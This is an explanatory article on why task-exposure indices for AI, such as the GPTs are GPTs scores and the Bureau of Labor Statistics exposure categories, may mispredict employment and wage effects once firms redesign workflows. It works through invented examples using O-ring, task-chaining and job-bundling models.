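# Why task-exposure indices may mispredict AI's effects on labor when workflows are redesigned

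## What task-exposure indices measure and what workflow redesign changes

A task-exposure index gives each occupation a score that estimates how much of its work artificial intelligence (AI) could do or speed up. Researchers build one by taking a list of the tasks in each occupation, judging AI's potential on each task separately, and averaging the judgments. Economists and government agencies use the scores to work out which workers AI might affect, often before any effect can appear in employment statistics.

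Task-exposure indices take the list of tasks as fixed, but employers can change it. A workflow is the ordered set of steps that produces a good or service, often spread over several jobs. A company that acquires a new technology can use it to speed up each step of its existing workflow, or it can redesign the workflow by changing which steps exist, their order or who performs them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, lists as one weakness of the scores that a fixed list of work cannot account for AI changing which tasks exist or restructuring workflows. It is harder to establish how much this weakness matters for predictions of jobs and wages.

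### How an index turns tasks into a score

Most indices start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O\*NET. The database covers more than 900 occupations and describes each one partly through short task statements. One statement for acute care nurses covers setting up, operating or monitoring invasive equipment such as ventilators and catheters. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) explains that workers and occupational experts write in to suggest new tasks, and the program decides whether to add them. The list therefore changes only after a job has changed and someone has reported it.

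The most widely cited index comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. The title plays on two meanings of the initials: generative pre-trained transformers, the type of large language model (LLM) behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. The authors worked with 19,265 task statements from 1,016 occupations. Raters imagined a worker of average expertise with access to an LLM and judged whether it would cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality means that the person receiving the output would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Each task received one of three labels:

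- E0, no exposure: an LLM cannot halve the time, or it lowers the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: an LLM in a plain interface such as ChatGPT can halve the time.
- E2, exposure through added software: the LLM alone is not enough, but raters could easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time. A tool that searches a company's own documents is one example.

"GPTs are GPTs" describes its 50% threshold as somewhat arbitrary. The threshold was chosen because raters could apply it easily, and it was set fairly high because real savings were expected to fall short of the estimates. The raters had in mind an LLM that could handle about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing of the past year unless the user supplied it. Current models far exceed both limits.

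Both human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric. The human raters were the authors and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They worked mostly from 2,087 broader descriptions of activities that several occupations can share, usually without knowing which occupations a description belonged to. One such description, "Execute sales or other financial transactions," covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks at a counter and an online merchant who emails a confirmation. GPT-4 rated every individual task and was shown the occupation each belonged to. The human and GPT-4 ratings sometimes differ, and the authors treat neither as the truth.

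To get from tasks to an occupation, the authors compute three sums. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks that carry each label, then:

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound and zeta an upper bound. Beta gives E2 tasks half weight to account for the extra investment their software requires. In most of the calculations, tasks that O\*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. The average isn't weighted by hours, so a five-minute task can count as much as one that takes all morning. "GPTs are GPTs" acknowledges that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, though using O\*NET's importance ratings made no significant difference to its findings.

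The paper's best-known figures use beta. About 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about software. On the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed if they use an LLM alone, while up to 49% have half or more exposed when other tools are included. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives the corresponding shares of jobs as 1.8% and just over 46%. Most of the measured exposure therefore came from software that raters could imagine, whether or not it existed yet.

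Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a potential effect on work. They do not separate technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them, or forecast when anyone will adopt it. They also warn that occupations may not break down entirely into tasks, that a task list can leave out tacit skills, and that some tasks cannot start until others finish. If the breakdown misrepresents how people do most of the work in an occupation, they write, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated."

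One of the rubric's worked examples shows how this can happen. The rubric rates negotiating purchases or contracts E2 because each side could write down its position and have an LLM resolve the dispute. The accompanying note says that many people would need to accept new tools first, but the score counts only the time saved.

### Other indices and their users

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose 2017 study of computerization set off much of this research, had experts label whole occupations they felt confident about instead of adding up task scores, then used a statistical classifier to label the rest. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans link the capabilities of AI systems to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. Michael Webb compares the text of patents with the text of task descriptions. The International Labour Organization (ILO) scores tasks from an international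 classification of occupations, which lets it cover countries that O\*NET does not describe. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review partly by ILO economists, reports high exposure for 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. Some newer measures replace judgments about what AI could do with records of what people ask chatbots to do. The indices differ enough that an occupation's rank can depend on which one a researcher picks.

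Lund and colleagues document how universities, companies and governments have used the 2023 scores in later work. This work includes studies of Denmark and the United Kingdom, which required first converting US occupational codes into other classifications. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's main source of employment figures, used Felten's scores and later Eloundou's to choose which occupations to examine for its ten-year job projections.

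In August 2026 the bureau released *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) alongside *Employment Projections* (2026), its outlook for 2025 to 2035. The categories sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure relative to one another, with 206 occupations in the top category. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the bureau combined five outside sources, three that compare AI's capabilities with tasks or abilities and two that draw on observed use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau cautions that the categories do not distinguish automation from assistance and are not forecasts of employment, wages or adoption. Even so, state agencies are already planning to use them. EDD, California's employment department, is working to combine measures of this kind with its own employment data to monitor the labor market.

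### An invented example: the invoice clerk

Suppose an invoice clerk has five tasks of equal weight: entering invoice data (E1), matching each invoice to an order (E1), querying discrepancies (E2), approving payment (E0) and filing records (E2). Two of the five tasks are E1, so alpha is 0.4. Beta also counts the two E2 tasks at half weight, which makes it 0.6, and zeta counts them at full weight, which makes it 0.8. If the clerk works 40 hours a week, eight on each task, and AI halves the time for every exposed task, the same work takes 24 hours. A beta of 0.6 or a zeta of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 60% or 80% of the job will disappear.

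Suppose the company connects its purchasing system to its suppliers' systems. Invoices now arrive as data, so hardly anyone types them in. Software compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, pays those that match and stores the result. A person steps in when the figures conflict or when a small supplier still sends paper. The clerk and the hours below are hypothetical.

| Task | Label | Hours before | Same steps, done faster | After redesign |
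|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter data | E1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Match to order | E1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Query discrepancies | E2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Approve payment | E0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| File records | E2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 24 | 12 |

The redesigned process takes half as many hours as the faster one, and it saves time on different tasks. Approving payment, which had no exposure, drops from eight hours to two because an invoice that agrees with its order no longer needs a separate decision. Querying discrepancies was an exposed task, but it still takes as many hours as before and now makes up two-thirds of the job. The clerk's exposure scores stay the same until O\*NET revises its list.

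Companies exchanged electronic invoices long before LLMs existed, so this redesign does not require AI. AI might still make it worthwhile, by reading irregular formats or by writing the code that joins the two systems. In the second case, the exposed task belongs to a programmer, and the clerk's task list would contain no sign of the connection.

The table contrasts two depths of change, and a third lies between them. In the shallowest, workers do the same steps faster. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of an accountant whose better software speeds up the work without changing who does what. Economists call this a change at the intensive margin. The halving test suits this kind of change well, since raters judged how much faster a worker could do an existing task.

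A deeper change moves steps between existing jobs. For example, AI might take over the matching, and the clerk might use the time saved to chase late deliveries, which a purchasing officer used to do. Both jobs keep their old titles, but chasing late deliveries is still on the purchasing officer's task list and missing from the clerk's.

In the deepest redesigns, steps disappear or employers redraw jobs. The task models that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review allow for machines taking over existing tasks and for new tasks arising. Data entry in the connected company fits neither description very well, because the company no longer needs a person or a machine to do the typing. If the company then gives the three clerks' remaining queries to one specialist in supplier disputes, it also moves the job boundary, meaning it changes which steps belong to one worker's job.

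Exposure indices may still be useful when workflows are redesigned, because they give high scores to jobs full of text and data, and those may be the jobs that companies most want to redesign. The clerk's zeta of 0.8 did pick out a job in trouble. If this holds generally, redesign changes how much exposed occupations are affected but leaves their ranking roughly intact. This argument is weaker for a manager elsewhere in the company whose main link to invoices was approving them.

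### From exposure to employment

A prediction based on exposure scores can be wrong about the size, direction, place or timing of an effect. The effect may be larger than predicted, as when the clerk's week shrinks to 12 hours instead of 24, or smaller, if auditors insist that a person check every invoice. The direction is wrong when jobs or wages rise although the forecast had them falling. The company might process invoices so cheaply that it sells the service to others and hires clerks, or the remaining clerks might earn more because only the difficult disputes are left.

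In an error of place, the effect falls on different workers than the index predicts. The supplier's staff who used to print and mail invoices may lose more work than the clerk does, although they work for another company. A prediction can also be right in every other respect but wrong about timing. The clerk's hours may hardly change for years while suppliers connect one by one, and then the company may cut the whole team at once.

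These errors come from the inferences used to turn exposure scores, which are only judgments about potential, into forecasts. One inference is that exposure leads to adoption, meaning actual use by workers or firms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the prevailing measures assess whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely automation is and how fast it happens. Eloundou and colleagues make a similar point about law, where an LLM's usefulness depends on whether lawyers can trust its output without checking the original documents. They also found that raters had difficulty with tasks such as meetings, where using an LLM would require several people to change their habits.

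Redesign adds to the delay because more people usually have to agree to it. The company in the example has to persuade its suppliers as well as its own staff. In the factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that productivity will grow much as it has in the past, partly because employers and workers can take time to fit new technology into business practices. The bureau adds that recent developments in AI have raised the prospect of faster technological progress.

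To affect employment, AI adoption must change who does what. If AI saves each of eight clerks five hours a week, the total equals one full-time clerk's hours, but no single clerk has become unnecessary. They may use the time to check invoices more carefully or clear a backlog. The payroll stays the same until a manager regroups the work, and an exposure score doesn't measure how easily a manager could do that.

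How reassigning work affects employment depends on demand. If the work on a given number of invoices falls from 40 hours to 24, the company needs as many clerks as before only if the number of invoices rises by two-thirds. After the redesign, the number would have to more than triple. A company's invoices depend on what it buys, so neither increase seems likely, but in other lines of work customers may want much more once the price falls. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the bureau's very high exposure category. The bureau projects that employment of customer service representatives will shrink by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%.

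## Models of work in which tasks depend on one another

Adding up the exposure of separate tasks has a basis in economic theory. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that when one part of an economy becomes slightly more efficient, overall productivity rises by the size of that improvement times the part's weight in the economy. The same arithmetic works for a single job. The invoice clerk's five tasks take equal time, so software that cuts data-entry time by 10% saves 2% of the week, and a 10% cut in matching time saves another 2%. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect on gross domestic product. It multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects, taken from existing exposure studies, by the average cost saving on those tasks.

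### When adding up works

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes even when tasks depend on one another. If a firm already arranges its work as cheaply as it can, that arrangement will still be very close to the cheapest after a slight improvement in one task, so rearranging the work saves little more. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, derives a similar result for the boundaries between jobs. Smooth technological change noticeably alters which tasks belong to an occupation, but the cost saving from moving the boundaries is usually second order. (For a 10% change, a second-order effect is on the scale of 10% of 10%, or 1%.) An index could therefore miss a lot of reorganization and still estimate costs fairly accurately if change is gradual.

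Recent estimates of AI's savings are large. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats Acemoglu's calculation with newer measurements. Acemoglu used an average productivity gain of 27% per task, taken from early studies of call centers and writing. The newer paper finds that each year of progress in frontier models is associated with an 8% cut in task time, and it uses an average gain of 175.1% for the coming decade. Multiplying this by the share of tasks affected (0.199) and labor's share of their cost (0.57) gives an economy-wide gain of about 19.9%. The same calculation with Acemoglu's 27% gives 3.1%.

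A gain of 175.1% means a worker finishes 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the time per item by 64%. If the formula uses that time saving instead, the result is 7.2%. The two measures are nearly equal for small changes. For example, a 5% gain in output per hour cuts the time per item by 4.8%. But for a 175.1% gain, using the gain in output rather than the time saving nearly triples the result.

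The clerk's redesigned job doesn't fit simple averaging in other ways too. Averaging assumes that changing one task does not affect the time or quality of the others, but the clerk's payment approvals shrank because the company changed the matching. Averaging also weights each task by its importance before the change, and the redesign altered those weights. And because connecting two companies' systems brings its saving all at once, the old arrangement is no longer close to the best one.

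Economists' models of tasks are more flexible than an exposure index. In *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), technology can both automate existing tasks and create new ones by reorganizing production or dividing labor more finely. The paper follows 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age and other characteristics, from 1980 to 2016. When automation took 10% of a group's tasks, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. Having 10% more new tasks raised relative wages by 8.5% and hours by 26%. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the change in wage differences between groups. These results are good evidence that tasks are a useful unit of analysis, but they depend on measuring new tasks as well as automation, and an exposure index covers only the tasks already on its list.

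### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, output is the product of how well people do each task, so one bad task can ruin the whole. Kremer named the theory after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a single worker whose employer can hand some tasks to machines.

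The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours it gets times the worker's productivity, a. Machines do a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the remaining n − k. Output changes as follows:

- before automation: (a × h/n)^n
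- after automation: θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker divides their time equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the share of time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Output is then (1/4)^4, or 1/256. If machines take over two tasks at a quality of 1/4, the same as the worker's, the worker can spend half their time on each of the other two. Output rises to 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/64, four times as much. If the tasks were separable, freeing half of the worker's time would only double output. Even if the machines were half as good as the worker, with a quality of 1/8, output would still be 1/256.

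| Tasks done by machines | Quality of each manual task | Output, relative to no machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | none left | 1 |

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that task-by-task reasoning is incomplete, because automating one task changes the return to automating others. In the table, the first machine adds 1.37 to output, the second adds 1.63 and the third adds nothing. They also find that firms automate in jumps and may need to adopt several machines together, even if the machines improve smoothly. Suppose renting a machine costs the equivalent of 1.45 units of output. One machine alone loses money, but two cost 2.9 and add 3, so the firm rents either two or none.

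In Gans and Goldfarb's model, labor income can rise under partial automation because automation makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. If a worker does one manual task 10% better, output rises by 10% with or without automation, but that gain is larger if automation has already raised output from 1 to 4. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect exposure indices to overstate displacement when tasks are complements. A reader could take a 50% exposure score to mean that half of the job will disappear, when the worker may have become more valuable.

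Employment still depends on demand, as it did for the invoice clerks. If customers won't pay for four times the output, the firm needs fewer workers. The gain in output also depends on how much a task improves when workers spend more time on it, and a clerk who spends twice as long approving an invoice probably doesn't approve it twice as well. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the same two machines would double output, the same gain that simple averaging gives, instead of quadrupling it.

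Some field evidence supports a milder version of the mechanism. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job of scanning and taking payment and a job of scanning only. Cashiers were more than 10% more productive at scanning when they did nothing else. The gain came from effort, because cashiers doing both tasks took longer over payments when they scanned faster.

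Workers outside supermarkets often have more say in how they use freed time. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) considers workers who enjoy some of their tasks. An hourly contract can set a minimum time for an enjoyable task but can't stop a worker from spending more time on it than the firm would like. The firm then has an additional reason to automate the task, because doing so limits the time spent on it.

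The O-ring model also implies that a job can be safe for a long time and then disappear. With three machines in place, the worker does the last task at quality 1. A machine can take over that task only if its quality is close to 1 or the wage saved makes up for worse output. The worker then has nothing left to do. aleximas argues that firms also have more reason to finish automating a job than to start. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains far more from the spending when that task is the last one left than when 19 others still need a person. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that such jobs would disappear abruptly, after a period in which the workers had become steadily more valuable.

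For the same reason, exposure scores may understate the risk to jobs with few tasks. The essay compares management consultants, who are highly exposed but have at least seven or eight distinct tasks, with long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving. Consultants can spend more time with clients if their slides are automated, but truck drivers would have little work left if driving were automated.

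Both comparisons take the tasks in a job as fixed. In the economics podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, Andrey and Seth find Kremer's O-ring theory persuasive for individuals but much less so for whole economies. One of their reasons is that an economy can reorganize a job to break the dependence between its tasks, by giving a worker's weakest task to someone else.

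### When one check covers several steps

Gans and Goldfarb's worker can do the tasks in any order. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat work as a fixed sequence of steps, every one of which the product needs, and allow three ways to do each step:

- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: AI attempts the step and a person checks the result. If one attempt takes the person time t to prompt and check, and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q, because the person repeats the attempt until it works.
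- Automated: AI does the step and passes the result straight to another AI step, and nobody looks at it in between.

In this model, an AI chain is a run of automated steps that must end in one a person checks. For example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the middle three steps in response to one request, and the data scientist would read only the draft. The expected time for a chain is t_r/∏q_i, where t_r is the time to check the last step and ∏q_i is the product of every step's chance of success. A longer chain fails more often, but each check doesn't take any longer.

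In one of the paper's examples, three consecutive steps have these costs in worker time:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately to whichever method takes the least worker time, a person does the first two and AI helps with the last, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three and a person checks only the last, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The chain succeeds about once in four attempts, but each attempt takes only 4 units of the worker's time. Most of the reduction comes from the first step, because the worker no longer spends 25 units doing or checking it.

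AI ends up doing the middle step despite being bad at it. Chaining only the middle and last steps would take 14.8, compared with 10.4 for handling them separately. But if a person did the middle step, the first step could no longer feed into a chain, and someone would have to do or check that first step.

None of the three steps would count as exposed under Eloundou and colleagues' halving test, since even on the last step AI saves only 44% of the time. But the chain cuts the time for the whole process by 60%, from 39 units by hand to 15.6. Exposure scores would badly understate AI's effect here, even though the judgment about each step was correct.

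### Why the order of steps matters

Demirer and colleagues' second example has two hard steps, with the same costs as the middle step above, and two easier steps. Each easier step takes 8 units to do by hand or 6 to check if AI does it, and AI has a 0.7 chance of success. On its own, an easier step would take 8.6 units with AI, so a person would do it by hand.

If easier and hard steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile, so the firm uses no AI and the process takes 8 + 6 + 8 + 6 = 28 units. If the two easier steps come first, AI can do both with one check, which takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 units. Doing the two hard steps by hand brings the total to about 24.2. An index that averages over steps gives both workflows the same score, even though AI does half the steps in one and none in the other. O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks.

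To measure how scattered the steps that AI can do are, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index. It has a simple form if every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand:

FI = Σ(1 − q_i) × min(t_i, 1/q_i) + Σq_i − Σq_(i−1)q_i

Here t_i is the time step i takes by hand, and q_i is the chance that AI succeeds at it. The formula gives the expected cost for a firm that could foresee which steps AI would get right the first time. Such a firm would check each unbroken run of successes once and handle every other step separately. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It multiplies the success rates of neighboring steps, so the index falls when steps that AI does reliably are adjacent.

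Suppose four steps take 3 units each by hand, and AI succeeds at two of them 90% of the time and at the other two 20% of the time. The index is 6.2 if the two reliable steps are next to each other and 6.7 if they alternate with the unreliable ones. The firm's lowest achievable costs are 7.2 and 8.2, so the index ranks the two orders correctly. The paper's proof guarantees only that the index lies between a quarter and five-quarters of the lowest achievable cost. That guarantee alone makes the ranking of two workflows certain only if one index is more than five times the other.

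Fragmentation may distort the size of the effects an exposure index predicts more than it distorts their ranking. If AI can do half the steps in a workflow, and those steps are randomly placed, it can do both steps in about a quarter of neighboring pairs. If it can do 80% of the steps, it can do both in about 64% of pairs. Chains of steps that AI can do should therefore increase faster than exposure does. An index would then overstate the effect on lightly exposed work and understate it on heavily exposed work, but often rank the two correctly.

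### Thresholds and the productivity J-curve

The chaining model also has implications for timing. Demirer and colleagues let a single number between 0 and 1 stand for the general quality of AI, and raise it to a power that reflects how difficult a step is. In a two-step example, the hard step takes 6 units by hand and succeeds with probability equal to quality to the 11th power. The easy step takes 8 units by hand and 4 to check, and its chance of success simply equals quality. The paper's cost formulas give these results:

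| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Worker time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | AI helps with the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | AI helps with the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both, one check | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | AI does both, one check | 4.0 |

The firm reorganizes at a quality of 0.5, when it first uses AI, and again at about 0.92, when it chains the two steps. Between these thresholds, each improvement in AI saves less time than the one before. Past the second threshold, the savings grow faster. From 0.6 to 0.9, the worker's time falls by about 2.2 units. At that pace, the improvement from 0.9 to 1 would save another 0.7 units, but it actually saves 6.4. A forecaster who extrapolated from savings measured before the second threshold would be wrong about both the size and timing of later savings, even with a perfect forecast of AI's quality.

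Demirer and colleagues link this to the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues described in 2021. Steam engines, electricity and computers brought only modest gains until firms reorganized production around them. In the J-curve, measured productivity can even fall at first, because firms spend heavily on new processes and training that the statistics don't count as output. The chaining model reproduces the late rise but not the dip, because its firm always picks the cheapest arrangement and can switch for free, so better AI never makes it worse off. Adding a cost of switching would delay the reorganization further.

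### What the chaining model leaves out

Firms in the model can redraw the boundaries between jobs in the long run, but the steps and their order are fixed, so the model covers only part of what redesign can change. A firm can hand data entry to AI, but it cannot make data entry unnecessary, as the invoice clerk's company did. Nor can it move the two easier steps next to each other, which would save 3.8 of 28 units in the four-step example. Where real firms can reorder their work, a scattered workflow may hold back AI only for a while.

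Another assumption is that failures are independent, both between steps and between attempts. If the same misunderstanding makes AI fail at two neighboring steps, the failures overlap and the chain succeeds more often than the formula predicts. If the two easier steps in the four-step example always failed together, both would succeed 70% of the time instead of 49%, and the chain would take 8.6 units instead of 12.2.

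Repeated failures have the opposite effect. The three-step chain took 15.6 units because a worker could retry until AI succeeded, which took about four attempts. If AI instead always succeeded or always failed on a given case, the worker would make one attempt and, 74% of the time, then do all three steps by hand. The expected time would be 33 units, only slightly less than the 35.4 units needed when each step is assigned separately. The chaining model therefore depends heavily on whether AI's errors are random or reflect fixed gaps in its ability.

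Checking a long chain is also likely to take more time than checking one step. A data scientist who reads only the final report may not be able to tell that AI used the wrong data. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking time could grow with the length of the chain and argue that chaining would still save time if the extra checking took less time than doing the added step separately. But the worker has to repeat the extra checking on every attempt. If each of the two unchecked steps in the three-step example added 3 units to a check, the full chain would take 39 units, as much as doing everything by hand. Chaining only the first two steps would still save time, at about 27 units for the whole process.

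Automated steps cost nothing in the model, an assumption the authors compare to a flat subscription. A firm that paid by use would pay for about twelve AI steps to get one successful run of the three-step chain. The authors expect the same forces to operate if firms were charged for each step, though chains would presumably be shorter.

### When doing one task helps with another

In Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, tasks are linked because doing one makes a worker better at related tasks, not because of their order or a need for checking. This may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of paying by the task. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) includes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing and the programmer is half as productive at debugging code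 that someone else wrote, debugging fills the whole day and AI saves no time.

If AI takes over the coding for a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day coding and half debugging, the programmer has to debug unfamiliar code. If that takes twice as long, debugging fills the whole day and AI saves no time. If the programmer is three-quarters as productive on unfamiliar code, debugging takes five hours and twenty minutes, and AI saves a third of the day instead of half. Once AI can also debug, all eight hours become free. Trammell concludes that automating the second half of a job should have much more effect than automating the first. Until AI can do the whole job, workers may keep doing some tasks that it could do, because the practice helps them with the rest. A task-exposure index would count the coding as exposed from the start and overstate the early savings.

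Machines may learn across tasks as well. Trammell argues that if they do, automating two jobs will have more than twice the effect of automating one. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data makes machines better at tasks they already do and makes it possible to automate new ones. Even when the model leads to full automation, the share of tasks left to workers shrinks ever more slowly in the long run.

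Tasks can also depend on one another through workers' private information. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models a firm that must assign tasks without knowing which ones its workers prefer. If this lack of information is a minor problem, automating one task makes the others cheaper and leaves workers with less of the gains. If it is a serious problem, automation can make the remaining tasks more expensive and leave workers better off. Automation could therefore have opposite effects on two jobs with the same exposure, depending on how well managers know their workers' preferences.

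### When an index overstates and when it understates

The models of multiplying quality, chains and learning concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gans and Goldfarb's claim is about displacement, and the other two models are mainly about time or output.

| Model | An index overstates | An index understates |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring | Job losses, if people keep some essential tasks and buyers want the extra output | Job losses, if a job has few tasks and machines are about to take the last |
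| AI chains | Time savings, if the steps AI can do are scattered | Time savings, if those steps cluster and a chain takes in others |
| Learning across tasks | Output gains, when AI takes the first few related tasks | Output gains, when AI takes the rest |

An index can err in both directions for the same job. A chain might save much more time than the index suggests, and the workers who check its output might still earn more, because their remaining tasks now limit the whole process. The errors can also change over time, because in all three models an index is more likely to exaggerate AI's effects when AI can do only a few of a job's tasks, and to understate them when it can do nearly all. If the models are right, small effects in the early years are weak evidence that later effects will be small.

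Studies that compare exposure with pay usually assume that the bundle of tasks in a job stays the same. An earlier version of Gans's paper on task bundling shows more generally that this assumption can give the effect of exposure on wages the wrong sign, and that the error can go in either direction. The direction depends on whether the firms most exposed to AI combine the surviving tasks into broad jobs or split them among specialists. Researchers have to observe how jobs changed to find this out, because economy-wide data won't reveal it. Demirer and colleagues show that their model can add up to a standard production function for the whole economy, whose parameters reflect how work is organized but can't be used to recover the workflows inside firms.

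## Models of job boundaries, expertise and demand

Two occupations can have the same exposure score, with every task rated correctly, yet employment or wages can rise in one and fall in the other after firms adopt AI. One reason is that a firm can change which steps belong to which job, and therefore which skills it pays for.

### Where firms draw the line between jobs

In the long-run version of their model of AI chains, Demirer and colleagues let the firm redraw job boundaries and let wages adjust. A job that requires more skills pays more, and the firm pays that wage for every hour, even when the worker is doing the easiest step. For each job, the labor cost of one unit of output is:

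wage bill = (sum of skills) × (sum of times + hand-off time)

Hand-off time is the time a worker spends passing unfinished work to the next person. It is short at a natural stopping point, such as a signed-off specification, and long where the next worker would have to reconstruct what came before. The paper's example is a professor who wipes the board. A lower-paid worker could do it, but finding and briefing someone in the middle of a lecture would cost more than a few minutes of the professor's time.

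Suppose an insurance claim needs two steps. Assessing the claim requires a skill of 3 and takes 2 hours. The paperwork that follows requires a skill of 1 and takes 4 hours. One person who does both costs (3 + 1) × (2 + 4) = 24. An assessor and a clerk together cost 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, plus 3 for each hour the assessor spends on the hand-off. Splitting the job is cheaper if the hand-off takes less than 14/3 hours, or 4 hours and 40 minutes.

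AI can push the firm either way, depending on what it changes:

| Situation | Hand-off time | One broad job | Two narrow jobs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, short hand-off | 4 | 24 | 22 | Two jobs |
| AI halves the paperwork time | 4 | 16 | 20 | One job |
| Before AI, long hand-off | 5 | 24 | 25 | One job |
| AI cuts the skill for assessing to 1 | 5 | 12 | 11 | Two jobs |
| AI shortens the hand-off | 3 | 24 | 19 | Two jobs |

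With a four-hour hand-off, the firm starts with an assessor and a clerk. Once AI halves the time the paperwork takes, it is cheaper for the assessor to do it, and the clerk's job disappears. Total working time falls from 10 hours to 4. AI directly saves only 2 of those 6 hours, and the other 4 are saved because the hand-off is no longer needed. An exposure index would have correctly identified the clerk as the affected worker but understated the loss of working time.

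When a hand-off takes five hours, the firm starts with one broad job. Suppose AI makes assessing claims easier but no faster. Eloundou and colleagues' halving test would show no exposure, because it measures only time. But the firm would still replace the broad job, which pays 4 an hour, with two jobs that each pay 1 an hour.

Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether AI will broaden or narrow jobs. That depends on how much skill and time AI removes, how costly the remaining hand-offs are, and how wages are set. Adding up skills assumes that the two steps have none in common. In Gans's model of task bundling, a job's wage depends only on its most expert task. The broad job would then cost 3 × 6 = 18, and splitting it would be cheaper only if the assessor's hand-off took less than 2 hours and 40 minutes.

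Gans also concludes that automation splits a job when the machine has a standard interface, so that other workers can easily pick up its output. If operating the machine takes knowledge that only the jobholder has, the job may widen instead. AI can also change job boundaries without automating any task, by making context easier to pass on. A firm may keep its most expert job intact while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task, as happened to the insurance clerk.

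*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) focuses on how much it costs to separate a job's tasks. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other. In a weak bundle, the tasks cost little to separate, so AI takes one over and the job narrows. Workers then lose if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the person still does both tasks, which protects the job and the worker's share of the revenue.

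Notes on a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance list some reasons a job's tasks may stay bundled. Workers may need to synchronize their actions, one task may supply knowledge for another, or an employer may be able to measure only the joint result. The notes use radiology as an example. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The specialty is now among the highest paid and is hiring at record levels, although the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace its doctors.

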